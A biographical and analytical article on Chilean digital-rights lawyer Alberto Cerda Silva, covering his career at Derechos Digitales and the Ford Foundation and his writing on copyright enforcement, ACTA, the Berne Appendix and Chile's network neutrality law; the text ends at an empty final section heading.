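# Alberto Cerda Silva: Chilean law professor and digital-rights advocate

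## Education, posts and the founding of Derechos Digitales

Alberto Jacob Cerda Silva is a Chilean lawyer who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile and writes about copyright, privacy and internet regulation. He worked for Derechos Digitales, a non-governmental organisation based in Chile that works on human rights and digital technology across Latin America. In 2014, after studying digital rights and campaigning for them, he became a program officer at the Ford Foundation, a large philanthropy in New York, where he had a say in which campaigners it funded.

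Copyright exceptions and personal data protection recur in his work. A copyright exception lets people use a protected work without the owner's permission, for instance for teaching. Cerda Silva and Ruiz Gallardo (2010) explain in *Internet, Copyright y Derecho* that the user owes no payment either, unlike under a compulsory licence, where the law grants the permission but the creator still gets paid. Libraries, museums and schools usually depend on exceptions, and so does the internet, because information crosses it through temporary copies on many machines. Personal data protection is the body of law that governs how companies and public bodies collect, keep and use information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over it.

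### Degrees and legal posts

The fullest record of his career is ANID's *Alberto Jacob Cerda Silva*, a profile on the website of Chile's national research agency, though it describes all four of his degrees with the single word "Law". Universidad de Chile's *Academics*, the law faculty's staff page, names the degrees and omits the years. Together they give this chronology:

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
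|---|---|---|
| 1999 | First degree in law | University of Chile |
| 2003 | Master's in public law | University of Chile |
| From 2003 | Teaching, part time | University of Chile |
| 2003–2006 | Legal adviser, part time | Administrative corporation of the judiciary |
| 2005–2007 | Legal adviser, part time | Ministry of Economy |
| From 2007 | Director of studies, part time | Derechos Digitales |
| 2010 | LL.M. (a one-year master's) in International Legal Studies | Georgetown University |
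| 2014–2022 (other sources: 2023) | Program officer, full time | Ford Foundation |
| 2018 | Doctorate in law | Georgetown University |

Georgetown's research doctorate in law is the Doctor of Juridical Science (S.J.D.), though the faculty page lists it as a PhD. His dissertation was on human rights, copyright and internet regulation in Latin America, according to a short biography published during his Ford years by CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre on technology law.

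Scholarships paid for much of this. A Fulbright grant from the US State Department and an award from Georgetown's law school covered the master's year, from August 2009 to May 2010. A third scholarship, offered jointly by the Fulbright Commission in Chile and the state research commission CONICYT, ran from August 2010 to August 2014, ending four years before he received his doctorate. *Alberto Jacob Cerda Silva*, an entry of about 2015 in NIC Chile's list of arbitrators, describes him as still finishing the degree, so he must have completed it while working full time for Ford. NIC Chile is the registry for .cl internet addresses, and its arbitrators are lawyers who settle disputes over who may hold them.

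In 2005 and 2006, Cerda taught while advising both the ministry and the judiciary's administrative corporation, which manages the courts' money, buildings and computer systems. None of his biographies describes what the advice concerned.

### How Derechos Digitales began

Cerda and Claudio Ruiz, his co-author on the 2010 book, described the origins of Derechos Digitales in an interview with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of internet-rights groups. Cerda said that most of the founding members were academics or students at the University of Chile's centre for information technology law. They set up an NGO because the university's bureaucracy kept them from reacting in time to political debates on internet regulation, he said. Sociologists, journalists and designers later joined the lawyers. Ruiz added that the newcomers changed the group's methods,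 which came to include activism and grassroots work as well as formal lobbying.

Cerda told APC that Derechos Digitales began in 2003, but a history the organisation published for its twentieth anniversary puts its "formal founding" in 2005. The oldest text on its present website, an explanation of free software, dates from May of that year. The group was probably already working before it legally existed, which would explain the different dates. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Claudio Ruiz*, a minor source, fits this explanation, since it dates Ruiz's joining to the second half of 2004, before the formal founding.

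Sources disagree about who founded Derechos Digitales, but the best-supported name is Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela, Cerda's colleague in the law faculty. The anniversary history calls Álvarez "the founder and then-director". The faculty page and a biography at Digitally Connected, a network concerned with young people and digital media, also call him a founder. But *Claudio Ruiz*, a biography at Harvard's internet research centre, the Berkman Klein Center, credits Ruiz with founding the organisation in 2003, which the wiki entry contradicts.

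The evidence that Cerda was a founder is weaker. One biography, in the Global Network of Social Justice and Digital Resilience's *About the Network*, calls him "a founding member and international affairs director" of Derechos Digitales. He chairs that network's advisory board, so the wording may well be his own. In the APC interview he says "we" when describing the decision to become an NGO, which suggests that he was there, although people also say "we" of organisations they joined later. The anniversary history does not mention him. The research agency's profile dates his post as director of studies from 2007, but he could have been a member for years before taking that title.

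The record confirms that Cerda held a senior post at Derechos Digitales from 2007 and wrote under its imprint. He was plausibly one of several founding members, but the only source for this is one biography. The evidence does not support calling him a "co-founder" if that implies a role equal to Álvarez's.

### The first campaigns

The group first focused on free software, open licences and free expression. It adapted the Creative Commons licences for Chile. Authors use these standard terms to let others reuse their work on stated conditions. Álvarez argued in 2005 that intellectual property was acting as a "gag" on expression. The background to this was a trade agreement that Chile had just signed with the United States. Cerda recalled widespread discontent at the intellectual property rules it required and at the exclusion of civil society from the talks. People worried about access to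 medicines and the effects on schools and small local publishers.

The organisation had its breakthrough in copyright reform. In 2007 the government of Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill to implement the trade agreement and widen the exceptions for access to knowledge and culture. Ruiz told APC that prospects looked poor because the agreement worked against wider exceptions. Librarians, public universities and independent publishers supported the exceptions but lacked lawyers to argue their case in Congress. Derechos Digitales did the legal work, and its allies gave it standing with legislators.

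The campaigners combined lobbying with a public campaign, "I am not a criminal", which aimed to show members of Congress that without reform their own children could end up in jail. A second campaign, "Fair treatment for all", explained the bill to the public. Cerda thought the decisive step was getting people to discuss a highly technical law over Sunday lunch, and he remembered it being covered on morning television. In his view, the record industry and the copyright lobby made a mistake by treating the subject as too complex for ordinary people, who felt talked down to. The process took more than three years. Ruiz said that many lawmakers used the campaign's arguments and examples in their speeches on the day the law passed. This evidence of the campaign's influence comes from the campaigners themselves, and it does not separate their effect from that of the government, which had put the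 exceptions into the bill.

The organisation also took up individual cases. In a 2007 column Cerda described a Chilean department store that had used a picture of a punk panda from the photo-sharing site Flickr in an advertising campaign. The artist had released it under a Creative Commons licence that required credit and ruled out commercial use, and the store ignored both conditions. After Derechos Digitales stepped in, the store settled, and much of the money equipped a computer room at a state school in Chillán. The column is one of nearly a hundred that Cerda and Ruiz wrote over about two years for the online magazine *Terra*. Derechos Digitales published fewer than half of them as the 2010 book, with support from the Ford Foundation, which hired Cerda four years later.

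### The Ford Foundation

As a program officer in the Ford Foundation's technology and society programme, Cerda looked for organisations whose work fit the foundation's aims, developed proposals with them, recommended grants and tracked how the money was used. The programme funds civil society groups in the United States and abroad that want digital technology designed and governed fairly. Cerda supported groups around the world, especially in the Global South, that worked on internet policy from a human rights standpoint. His colleague Lori McGlinchey, now the programme's director, led grantmaking on broadband access, surveillance and discriminatory predictive software.

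Cerda is named in connection with few grants. The clearest case is the Global Network of Social Justice and Digital Resilience, which Ford gave $15 million in seed funding. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford Launches Global Network to Help Social Justice Groups Manage Risks* (2023) quotes him at length as the responsible officer. The network brings together ten organisations that help other civil society groups with technology, from repairing hacked websites to finding spyware on journalists' phones. He said Ford decided during the pandemic that social justice groups in the Global South needed a large investment of this kind. The foundation deliberately kept the term "digital resilience" vague so that the money could pay for defence and for other useful things, such as online fundraising.

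He argued for placing the work in the South because of practical differences. Apple phones are common in the North, while Android dominates elsewhere. In many places a whole community shares one phone, one computer and one connection, so "digital security is much more collective" and advice written for a person with a private device works less well there. He also argued that such groups come under attack because their mission is to challenge power, and the powerful defend their privileges.

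He said most of the resources of the network, which he was able to finance at Ford, would go to letting the groups meet, think and work together. He had wanted something similar as an activist. In the APC interview, he complained that too many international forums were deciding questions of public importance for an organisation like his to attend them all, and he called for networks through which groups could share skills.

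His background probably made him a better-informed grantmaker. It also raises the question of conflicts of interest, because his former employer received Ford money while he worked at Ford. Ford Foundation's *To implement a collaborative rapid response fund* records $200,000 for Derechos Digitales, under its full legal name, in April 2020 and a further $100,000 in March 2021. The money went to a fund for advocacy, public campaigns and lawsuits on digital rights in Latin America. The record lists no program officer, so it does not link Cerda to the decision. The 2010 book shows that the two institutions had a relationship before he joined Ford.

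Derechos Digitales was then among the first ten members of the $15 million network. One safeguard was that, according to Inside Philanthropy, an independent board of seven funders and experts would manage the network and choose the grantees. The network's page lists a seven-member advisory board, presumably the same body, and five of the seven have ties to Ford. Cerda is the chair, McGlinchey runs the Ford programme, Graciela Selaimen and Samar Verma are former Ford program officers, and Andrew Puddephatt has long been a consultant to the foundation. Selaimen also co-founded Nupef, a Brazilian member of the network. Claudio Ruiz, who sits on the board of Derechos Digitales, has been director of Tecnología Crítica, the firm that manages the network day to day.

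Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field where the same few dozen people have known each other for twenty years, and they are not evidence of favouritism. They do mean that the board is "independent" in the sense of being separate from Ford's ordinary grantmaking, not in the sense of being made up of outsiders. The page gives no appointment dates, so Cerda may not have been a member when the board picked Derechos Digitales. These records contain no complaint about his conduct and no rule on when an officer must step aside.

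### Since leaving Ford

Cerda probably left his Ford post in 2023. The network's biography dates the post to 2014–2023, and Inside Philanthropy still described him as a program officer in November 2023, though the research agency's profile gives 2022 as the end date.

The same profile lists him as director of studies at Derechos Digitales "to date", which also looks out of date. He does not appear on the organisation's current staff and board page, *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*. The treasurer listed there, Roberto Cerda, is a different person. The network's biography places his work for Derechos Digitales before his time at Ford. If that order is right, he did not work for Ford while on the staff of one of its grantees, although a literal reading of the agency's profile would imply that he did.

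He has since returned to university work in Chile. A conference programme from Universidad del Desarrollo (2024) lists him as a speaker on Latin America's place in the debate over data protection and trade. The agency and the faculty page still list him as an assistant professor, but Universidad de Chile's *Introducción a la Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), the programme of a short course he coordinated, calls him an associate professor, most likely because he has been promoted and the older pages have not been updated. By April 2026 he was director of the university's Centre for Studies in Law, Technology and Society, according to Universidad de Chile's *Cumplimiento digital y gestión de riesgos corporativos 2026* (2026). Álvarez, who had headed Chile's national cybersecurity agency in the meantime, teaches on the same course.

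## Writing on copyright law and its enforcement

Cerda published most of his copyright scholarship between 2008 and 2016. He argued that states enforce copyright online in ways that intrude on ordinary people's rights, and that international treaties leave poorer countries too little room for exceptions.

His doctoral dissertation takes up the first complaint. Georgetown's law library lists it as *Human Rights and Copyright* (2018), with a subtitle about the human rights problems that criminal prosecution and online enforcement raise in Latin America. The catalogue entry has no abstract, so it does not show what he concluded. The best guides to his argument are the articles he wrote as a doctoral student. One grew out of a paper on intermediaries and human rights in Latin America that he presented in Budapest in 2012. The rights he discusses most are privacy, data protection, free expression,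 the presumption of innocence and due process. The case for criminal penalties rests on the harm that piracy does. In *Criminal Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights in Latin America*, Vélez and Vélez (2025) note that many see criminal law as a last resort, but that states can use it against counterfeiting and copyright piracy because of the harm they do.

### ACTA and the identification of internet users

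The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing intellectual property that the United States, the European Union, Japan and eight other countries negotiated in secret between 2008 and 2010. Its sponsors presented it as a measure against commercial counterfeiters. In *Enforcing Intellectual Property Rights by Diminishing Privacy*, Cerda Silva (2011) argued that it targeted ordinary internet users and would help expose their identities.

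Copyright has never in itself given an owner the right to know who is using a work, but an owner who wants to pursue an individual online has to find out. The owner, or a firm working for it, sees someone sharing a film and records the IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) with the date and time. Usually only the access provider can match this to a customer, because it may give the same number to different customers at different times. If the provider opens its records, the owner gets a name and home address and can sue or file a criminal complaint. But the records only identify a connection, and the person sharing the film may have been a guest or a cybercafé customer. Providers first kept these records for billing, and later because cybercrime laws required it.

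The ACTA draft of April 2010 would have obliged member states to let right holders obtain subscribers' identities "expeditiously". By August the negotiators had changed "shall" to "may". Under the final Article 27, a state may empower its authorities to order disclosure once a right holder has filed a legally sufficient claim.

Cerda Silva thought the optional version was still dangerous, because countries might face political pressure to adopt whatever the treaty recommended. He also found the clause too broad, because it covered trademarks as well as copyright, and civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions. The treaty did not define "online service provider", set no limit on how long providers could keep data, and gave subscribers no specific procedure for defending themselves.

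Some existing law set stricter conditions for identifying alleged infringers. In the United States, a right holder who wants a quick subpoena must swear that it seeks the name only to protect copyright, and a federal appeals court held in 2003 that such subpoenas do not reach companies that only provide internet access. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Spanish music producers and the telephone company Telefónica, that EU law did not require states to order disclosure in civil cases but allowed them to if they balanced the fundamental rights involved.

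Cerda proposed allowing disclosure in criminal piracy cases and prohibiting it in civil ones. This is the weakest part of the article, because a right holder who cannot identify a defendant in a civil court has an incentive to file a criminal complaint instead, and criminal enforcement is half of the human rights problem his dissertation describes. Requiring a judge's order in both kinds of case would protect users without encouraging criminal complaints.

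The US Trade Representative stated in March 2010 that ACTA would not lead to the monitoring of individuals, and the European Commission said in April that it would not limit civil liberties. These assurances carry little weight, since the April draft still made disclosure mandatory. The final text is a better defence of ACTA because it requires fair and proportionate procedures with safeguards against abuse, and refers expressly to privacy and free expression. Another point in ACTA's favour is that several of the negotiating countries already had disclosure laws.

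Cerda Silva accepted that states could build judicial control on these clauses, but he considered them too general to protect anyone by themselves. That is a fair criticism of a treaty meant to harmonise national laws, but it does not support his stronger claim that ACTA deprived countries of the freedom to protect privacy. In a 2010 working paper of the same title, he had argued that the draft set a standard beyond any country's existing law. The change from "shall" to "may" greatly weakened that objection.

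He was also worried about "three strikes" policies, under which a provider disconnects customers after repeated warnings about infringement. The first leaked drafts mentioned such a policy in a footnote. The final text left it out but kept a clause on cooperation within the business community, and Cerda thought providers might agree privately to disconnect people to avoid lawsuits. He describes the clause as an obligation to promote cooperation, but it commits states only to "endeavour to promote" it.

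Cerda Silva's warning that data protection could become a serious obstacle to ACTA in the European Parliament held up better. EU law barred transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection, while ACTA expected its members to share information across borders. He overstated the problem by writing that none of the other negotiating parties met the EU standard, since his own footnote lists Switzerland, which took part in the talks, as meeting it.

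In its second opinion on ACTA, in April 2012, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called for a correct balance between intellectual property and privacy, according to Oosterveld of the University of Amsterdam. After street protests in several countries, the European Parliament rejected the treaty on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. ACTA needed six ratifications to enter into force, and only Japan ratified it. Opponents also objected to the secrecy of the talks and to the risks for free expression, so the vote does not show that Parliament accepted Cerda's argument in particular.

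### Chile's court-order rule

Chile's 2003 trade agreement with the United States required it to limit the liability of internet intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or link to material supplied by others. Congress did this in Law 20.435 of May 2010, the reform on which Derechos Digitales had campaigned. Cerda Silva (2014) presented *Limitación de responsabilidad de los prestadores de servicios de Internet* as the first study of the rules since their adoption.

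Under the law's "safe harbour", a provider that meets certain conditions owes no damages for infringements by its users. If a provider fails to meet them, the right holder must still prove its case under the ordinary rules on civil liability. The conditions depend on the service. An access provider is protected if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter its content. A hosting service or search engine must remove or block material once it has "effective knowledge" that the material is unlawful, which the law defines as notice of a court ruling. Under the US system, a host must act promptly on a right holder's own notice to keep its protection.

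A private complaint has less effect in Chile. The provider must forward it to the user within five working days, but may not reveal the user's name to the complainant. Cerda describes these notices as educational, on the assumption that most people infringe without realising it. He also objects that a right holder must collect information such as IP addresses before sending a notice, and argues that neither the users nor the law had authorised it to process such personal data. As the harshest measure against users, the law requires providers to have terms for ending the contracts of those whom a court has found to be repeat infringers.

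The case for involving a judge rests largely on hosts' incentives. A host risks paying damages if it keeps an unlawful video online but loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful one, so it will tend to delete after a complaint, even when the user was quoting or criticising the work, which the law may well allow. People can exploit this to silence others. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) and the free-expression group Article 19 published a white paper advising journalists on how to keep their work online when they face such copyright complaints.

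Right holders reply that courts are too slow and that piracy is expensive. The Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment, an industry coalition, cites an estimate that piracy costs the audiovisual business in Latin America $733 million a year. This regional figure does not measure how much of the loss better enforcement would prevent or what Chile's rule costs. The US Trade Representative has repeatedly asked Chile to change its rules to allow more effective action against infringement.

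One of Cerda's own examples helps the right holders' case. A Chilean website streamed professional football matches until it reached an agreement with the right holders. A live match loses most of its value after ninety minutes, so even a quick court order would come too late. Article 85 Q of the amended copyright act requires the judge to order removal promptly once a request is in order, but that is still likely to take days. Judicial control therefore works best in disputes over whether a use is lawful, and worst when the infringement is obvious and the harm immediate.

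### Exceptions and the Berne Appendix

The 2010 reform also widened Chile's copyright exceptions. In 2008, while at Derechos Digitales, Cerda had edited *Acceso a la Cultura y Derechos de Autor*, a multi-author study of exceptions and limitations. In the chapter on Brazil, Pedro de Paranaguá Moniz wrote that the country should adopt compulsory licences on the model of the Berne Appendix, despite their complexity. Cerda Silva (2012) argued in *Beyond the Unrealistic Solution for Development Provided by the Appendix* that the model does not work.

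The Berne Convention of 1886 is the main international treaty on copyright. It sets minimum standards of protection and restricts exceptions through a "three-step test". An exception must apply only to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Developing countries wanted more freedom to supply schools and universities with books, so in 1971 the member states added the Appendix, which lets them grant compulsory licences for translations used in teaching, scholarship or research, and for reprints used in systematic instruction.

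Suppose that an American publisher brings out an engineering textbook on 1 March 2022, and that a university in a Spanish-speaking developing country wants to translate it. Under Article II of the Appendix and the related rules, the process is as follows:

1. The country must have notified the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for intellectual property, that it intends to use the Appendix. It must also have passed a law setting up the licensing procedure.
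2. The university waits three years from publication, until 1 March 2025. If an authorised Spanish translation is already in print by then, it cannot get a translation licence.
3. The university asks the right holder for permission and meets a refusal, or searches diligently and cannot find the right holder.
4. It waits another six months, so the earliest date for a licence is 1 September 2025. If the right holder publishes a Spanish translation during this period, the application fails.
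5. With a licence, the university can publish its translation but generally cannot export it. It must pay royalties at the rate that parties in the two countries would normally negotiate.
6. If the right holder later publishes a comparable translation at a reasonable price, the licence ends, though the university may distribute its remaining copies.

The wait is longer because Spanish is in general use in Spain, a developed country. For a language that no developed country generally uses, such as Guaraní in Paraguay, the two periods are one year and nine months, and the earliest date would be 1 December 2023. The Appendix also lets countries that share a language agree to shorten the three-year period, but not for English, French or Spanish. Cerda wants to abolish such protection for "colonial languages".

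Three and a half years is a long time for a book on computing or medicine, but costs may be the bigger obstacle. Cerda Silva notes that about 54 percent of the books published in Chile in 2010 had print runs under 500 copies. If the legal work for a licence cost $5,000, it would add at least $10 to each copy of such a book, before translation fees and royalties.

His evidence that countries do not use the Appendix is strong. In 2011 only 15 of the Berne Convention's 164 members had a current notification, and only three of those (Bangladesh, Jordan and Thailand) had laws that matched the Appendix. He found no evidence that any of them had issued a licence. Cuba was the only Latin American country with a notification. Mexico had a workable law, but an official told him nobody had ever used it. In Chile, a proposal for similar licences failed during the debate on the 2010 reform, so a Chilean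 university could not begin the process above. The reform lets it translate only short fragments for textbooks without permission.

Defenders of the Appendix can argue that it may work without anyone issuing a licence. A publisher who knows that a government could license a translation has a reason to agree to one voluntarily, and a WIPO handbook suggests that the Appendix may have this effect. The number of licences issued therefore can't disprove the argument. But the threat is credible only if governments could carry it out, and most developing countries have not taken even the first step towards doing so.

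Cerda proposes a new treaty with these main features:

- It would cover speakers of minority languages in rich countries as well as developing countries.
- Commercial publishers would pay for compulsory licences, while translation and copying for education, research and other non-commercial purposes would be free.
- It would apply expressly to digital works. He believes that the Appendix already does, but most scholars disagree.
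- Licensees could export their books. Argentina has only about 100,000 Guaraní speakers, but together with those in Brazil and Paraguay they form a market of around six million.
- An international body could issue licences when a government neglects or unreasonably refuses to do so.

Critics object that such plans make authors pay for development. Cerda replies that authors would receive royalties from markets where they now earn nothing, because nobody translates their books. This is a good defence of paid licences, but it does not cover his proposal for free educational use. Students are the main buyers of textbooks, so a free translation could take most of the market for an authorised one. His plan would probably fail the three-step test in such cases, unless the new treaty relaxed the test.

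He doubted that WIPO would agree to anything so broad, since rich countries were resisting even a treaty on access for people with disabilities. He thought a regional agreement in South America might be a more realistic first step. WIPO's members did adopt a treaty for blind and visually impaired readers at Marrakesh in 2013, which suggests that mandatory exceptions are politically possible when they are narrow, unlike the ones he proposed.

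### Latin America's own copyright tradition

Cerda's historical work helps explain why he considers the Berne rules a poor fit for the region. According to his 2012 paper, American states built a separate system, beginning with a treaty signed in Montevideo in 1889. Each country decided how long protection lasted. Authors had to register their works, and unregistered works fell into the public domain. The American states also generally refused to let European countries join. Cerda attributes this to economic interest, since countries that imported most of their books gained little from strong protection for foreign authors.

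One argument against this policy is that it may harm the importing countries themselves. The jurist Delia Lipszyc argued that unprotected foreign works displace domestic ones, since a publisher who can print a foreign novel without paying royalties has less reason to pay a local writer. Cerda replies that foreign works under a compulsory licence do earn royalties. That answers her objection to the Appendix, but not to the older American system or to free exceptions.

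The separate system gradually declined. The American states dropped compulsory registration in 1946, and many developing countries worldwide later joined the Berne Convention because World Trade Organization members had to accept the convention's standards. The convention had 83 members in 1990 and about twice as many two decades later. Cerda thinks many governments may have accepted its standards to gain markets for their farm exports, not because they agreed with them. *Evolución histórica del Derecho de Autor en América Latina* (2016) also covers the region's history, and ANID lists an article by him on the convergence of copyright law in the Andean Community, a trade bloc of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru.

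The Andean Community's common copyright rules, Decision 351 of 1993, permit some exceptions but do not let members grant compulsory licences beyond what the Berne Convention or the Universal Copyright Convention allows. Bolivia's copyright act lets the government authorise the use of a work in the public interest if it pays fair compensation. Cerda Silva found no evidence that Bolivia had ever used this power, and he thought it unclear how far it would survive a conflict with the Andean rules.

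## Writing on human rights, network neutrality and personal data

In June 2013, a year before he joined the Ford Foundation, Cerda published two articles that extended his concern for users' rights beyond copyright. One criticised how the US government was promoting human rights online. The other defended network neutrality, the rule that access providers must not block, slow or favour lawful traffic according to its content or source. In a commentary from about 2016, he argued that governments should help people get online so they can make themselves heard.

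### Internet Freedom

From about 2010, the US government and technology companies promoted a policy agenda called "Internet Freedom", which aimed to keep the internet open and uncensored. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, was its best-known advocate. In a February 2011 speech, she compared the internet to a public square where people can hold a rally, sell vegetables or talk in private. She wanted governments to commit to protecting human rights online as they do offline.

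Cerda Silva (2013) argued in *Internet Freedom Is Not Enough* that this agenda gives a skewed view of how human rights matter online, and he suggested what a more comprehensive approach should include. The article's keywords include digital citizenship, internet governance and corporate responsibility, which suggests that he wanted more attention to who runs the internet and how companies behave. The article appeared in Portuguese, Spanish and English in issue 18 of *Sur International Journal on Human Rights*, which mainly publishes work from the Global South.

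The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Internet Freedom Without Imperialism* later made a similar complaint in more detail. It argues that the US government's focus on opposing censorship and leaving business unregulated made its agenda too narrow for other countries to accept fully, and neglected other human rights. If an access provider slows down a newspaper's website because the newspaper will not pay it, an agenda aimed at government censors offers the newspaper little help, because no government has interfered with the site.

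Clinton, however, defined the agenda more broadly than this. In her Issues in Science and Technology article *Internet Freedom and Human Rights*, she started from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and named religious practice and peaceful assembly alongside free expression. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Remarks on Internet Freedom*, she also told companies that they shared responsibility for free expression and should look beyond a quick profit.

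The agenda also had practical value. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human Rights First Praises Steps to Ensure Global Internet Freedom*, the advocacy group welcomed Clinton's pledges to confront governments that censor and spy on their citizens, and to train activists in using technology. In *Freedom Online*, the US official Michael Posner (2011) wrote that 23 countries met companies and civil society groups in the Netherlands in December 2011 to work on internet freedom. *The US Just Logged Off from Internet Freedom*, an article MacFie (2025) shared with an Internet Society discussion group, credits the American commitment with "giving cover and resources to those resisting repression" and laments that Washington has since abandoned it.

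The best argument for the agenda may be its timing. According to Global Partners Digital's *Human Rights Internet Framework Brief* (2013), the international human rights movement said almost nothing about how rights should apply online until 2011. When Clinton called for a global commitment in 2010, there were few fuller alternatives.

Cerda's criticism is still persuasive where it concerns companies. Clinton appealed to their conscience and praised the Global Network Initiative, a voluntary scheme. Neither the appeal nor the scheme gives customers a remedy when a provider blocks a service. In his essay on network neutrality, Cerda explains why he thought the state had to supply one.

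### How traffic discrimination can restrict speech

The essay appeared in *La libertad de expresión en la era digital* (2013), an issue of *Cuestión de Derechos*, an online journal from the Argentine civil rights group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles. The journal's biographical note describes Cerda Silva as "founder and director of international affairs" of Derechos Digitales. This second source makes it more likely that he helped found the organisation, although he may have supplied the wording of both biographies.

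Cerda defines network neutrality as a guarantee about the quality of a connection. A provider may not arbitrarily degrade the service, for example by slowing some communications, requiring particular equipment or obstructing particular services and content. Neutrality in this sense does not guarantee universal or cheap internet access, and a provider can still charge more for a faster connection. But it cannot sell a customer a fast connection and then slow down one video service because the provider owns a competing one.

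His simplest example of a restriction on speech comes from Guatemala, where mobile customers could reach only Facebook or a few other sites their phone company had approved. He compares this to turning a public square into a private television channel. He also writes that American operators blocked messages from the political opposition. That would be serious private censorship, but he supports the claim poorly. He presents it as fact at the start of the essay and as an allegation later, and he names no company.

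Paid priority, where a provider carries some websites' traffic faster for a fee, is a harder case because it doesn't silence anyone outright. Cerda argues that independent media, civil society groups and free software communities could not afford the fee and would end up with a second-class medium. How far this is true depends on how congested the network is. Giving one site priority barely affects the others when a line has spare capacity, but on a congested line it delays everyone else's data, and a small news site may lose readers to a richer one for reasons unrelated to its journalism.

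### Chile's neutrality law

Chile was the first country to pass a network neutrality law, Law 20.453 of August 2010. Cerda traces it to a series of disputes between telecommunications companies and their competitors or customers. From 2003 Voissnet, a small company selling phone calls over the internet, fought Telefónica in court for obstructing its cheaper service. Telefónica still had 53.2 percent of Chile's fixed phone lines at the end of 2012. In July 2007 the Supreme Court prohibited Telefónica from blocking or degrading internet telephony, but the judgment did not bind other providers.

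A citizens' group called NeutralidadSI accused another company, VTR, of slowing connections when customers used file-sharing programs. VTR denied it. A 2008 study by Vuze then ranked VTR among the world's leaders in artificially interrupting connections. Vuze made file-sharing software, so it had an interest in the result.

The bill began in 2007 as an amendment to consumer law and ended as a change to the general telecommunications act. It gives providers two main duties:

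- **Informing customers.** They must publish the speed and quality of their connections, including international ones, and the guarantees that come with the service.
- **Leaving traffic alone.** They must not block, hinder or discriminate against the content, applications and services that customers use or offer. Customers may also connect any lawful device that does not harm the network.

Cerda thinks publishing information is too weak by itself, since a provider could announce that it blocks a service and its customers might have no other provider to switch to. He describes two exceptions to the ban on interference. A provider may act to keep the network secure, and it may restrict a connection at the customer's request, as with parental controls.

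Cerda Silva had expected enforcement to be a problem, because ordinary users cannot easily tell whether a provider is slowing their traffic or the network is busy. By 2013 he was more optimistic. The regulator had issued detailed rules and taken action against reluctant providers, and was working with the University of Chile on Adkintun, a project that let users measure their connections. Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru had also passed neutrality laws. He concluded that the law had countered anti-competitive practices in Chile. The regulator's actions are good signs that the state took the law seriously, but he gives no figures comparing interference before and after 2010, so his account does not show how much the law changed providers' behaviour.

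Cerda also argues that Chile's constitution required such a law. In Chile, unlike in many countries, constitutional rights bind private parties as well as the state, so a person can take a company to court for violating them. Lawyers call this "horizontal effect", and Cerda says it prevails in Latin America. A customer could therefore bring a constitutional claim against a provider that blocks lawful speech. Cerda still wanted a statute, because constitutional rights are abstract and a regulator can supervise providers more efficiently than judges deciding one claim at a time.

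Yale law professor Jack Balkin explains in the same issue of Cuestión de Derechos that the law is different in the United States. The First Amendment does not oblige private providers to be neutral, so neutrality there depends on Congress or the regulator. Balkin agrees with Cerda about the danger, writing that providers free to discriminate would be the most powerful censors in the country.

International law offers some support for Cerda's view. In a brief on Colombia, the Centre for Law and Democracy (2026) argues that states must take positive steps to keep information flowing, which may include preventing private actors from interfering with free expression. But a general duty to protect speech leaves governments a choice of methods and does not by itself require a ban on paid priority.

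Some of Cerda's other constitutional arguments are less convincing. He claims that blocking a service violates the ban on intercepting communications, because interrupting a message counts as intercepting it. This stretches a rule that most people would understand as protecting secrecy. He also treats VTR's interference with file-sharing as discrimination against people, since it mainly affected gamers and people downloading files. Almost any technical decision affects some users more than others, so this argument would prohibit too much.

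The Chilean disputes Cerda describes were about cheap phone calls, access to the mobile market and file-sharing. None involved a provider suppressing political opinions. He acknowledges that legislators mentioned free expression less often than the rights of users and consumers. Competition and consumer protection better explain why Chile passed its network neutrality law, although free speech is a good reason to keep it.

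### The case against strict neutrality rules

Opponents of strict neutrality rules argue that competition will solve the problem, because customers who know that a provider is slowing a popular service will leave. Cerda found versions of this view in a 2010 European Commission consultation. Some governments thought discrimination was a temporary effect of network congestion, which new equipment would fix. Others thought it could be useful by letting companies sell different kinds of service, provided they told customers what they were doing. The American scholar Christopher Yoo, whom Balkin cites, argued that neutrality rules are unnecessary for competition and innovation and might even reduce them.

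This has a sound technical basis. A half-second delay ruins a video call but makes no difference to an email, so a network that treats them identically may serve everyone worse. The United States tried to allow for such cases in its rules of late 2010, which, as Cerda describes them, banned blocking but allowed "reasonable discrimination" and "reasonable" network management. He objects that these phrases could cover almost anything, including paid priority. A narrower rule could let providers treat all video calls alike while forbidding them to favour one company's calls.

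Cerda answers the competition argument by saying that Latin American markets do not work as the theory assumes. Customers know much less than providers do, and most telecommunications markets in the region are monopolies or, at best, oligopolies. In Chile, three companies had over 95 percent of the mobile market. Companies that sell connections, telephone service and content together also have a reason to obstruct their rivals. This is a strong argument for rules in Chile, though it would be weaker in a country where most households can choose among several independent providers.

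Voissnet won its case under ordinary competition law, before the neutrality law existed, but winning took about four years. In a separate case, the competition authority sued the three big mobile operators in 2007 for keeping out new entrants, and the Supreme Court did not rule against them until December 2011. A small company could easily fail in that time, so competition law alone may not be enough.

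Balkin also rejects the constitutional argument, made by some lawyers in the United States, that neutrality rules violate providers' own freedom of speech by taking away their control over what they transmit. He reasons that providers carry other people's speech, as telephone companies do, and nobody thinks a telephone company has a free-speech right to choose which calls to connect.

The most difficult objection to a strict neutrality rule is that it could take free access away from poor users. Under "zero-rating", a provider does not charge for the data that certain services use, and a family that cannot afford a full connection may be better off with free access to Facebook than with nothing. Chile nevertheless barred discriminatory zero-rating, as Varon Ferraz (2014) reported in *Latin America in a Glimpse*, a briefing prepared with Derechos Digitales and APC. Cerda's concern about Guatemala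 suggests support for such a ban, but his essay sets aside the cost of access as a separate policy goal. Banning these offers is much easier to justify if the government also makes full access affordable.

### Megaphones and access to the internet

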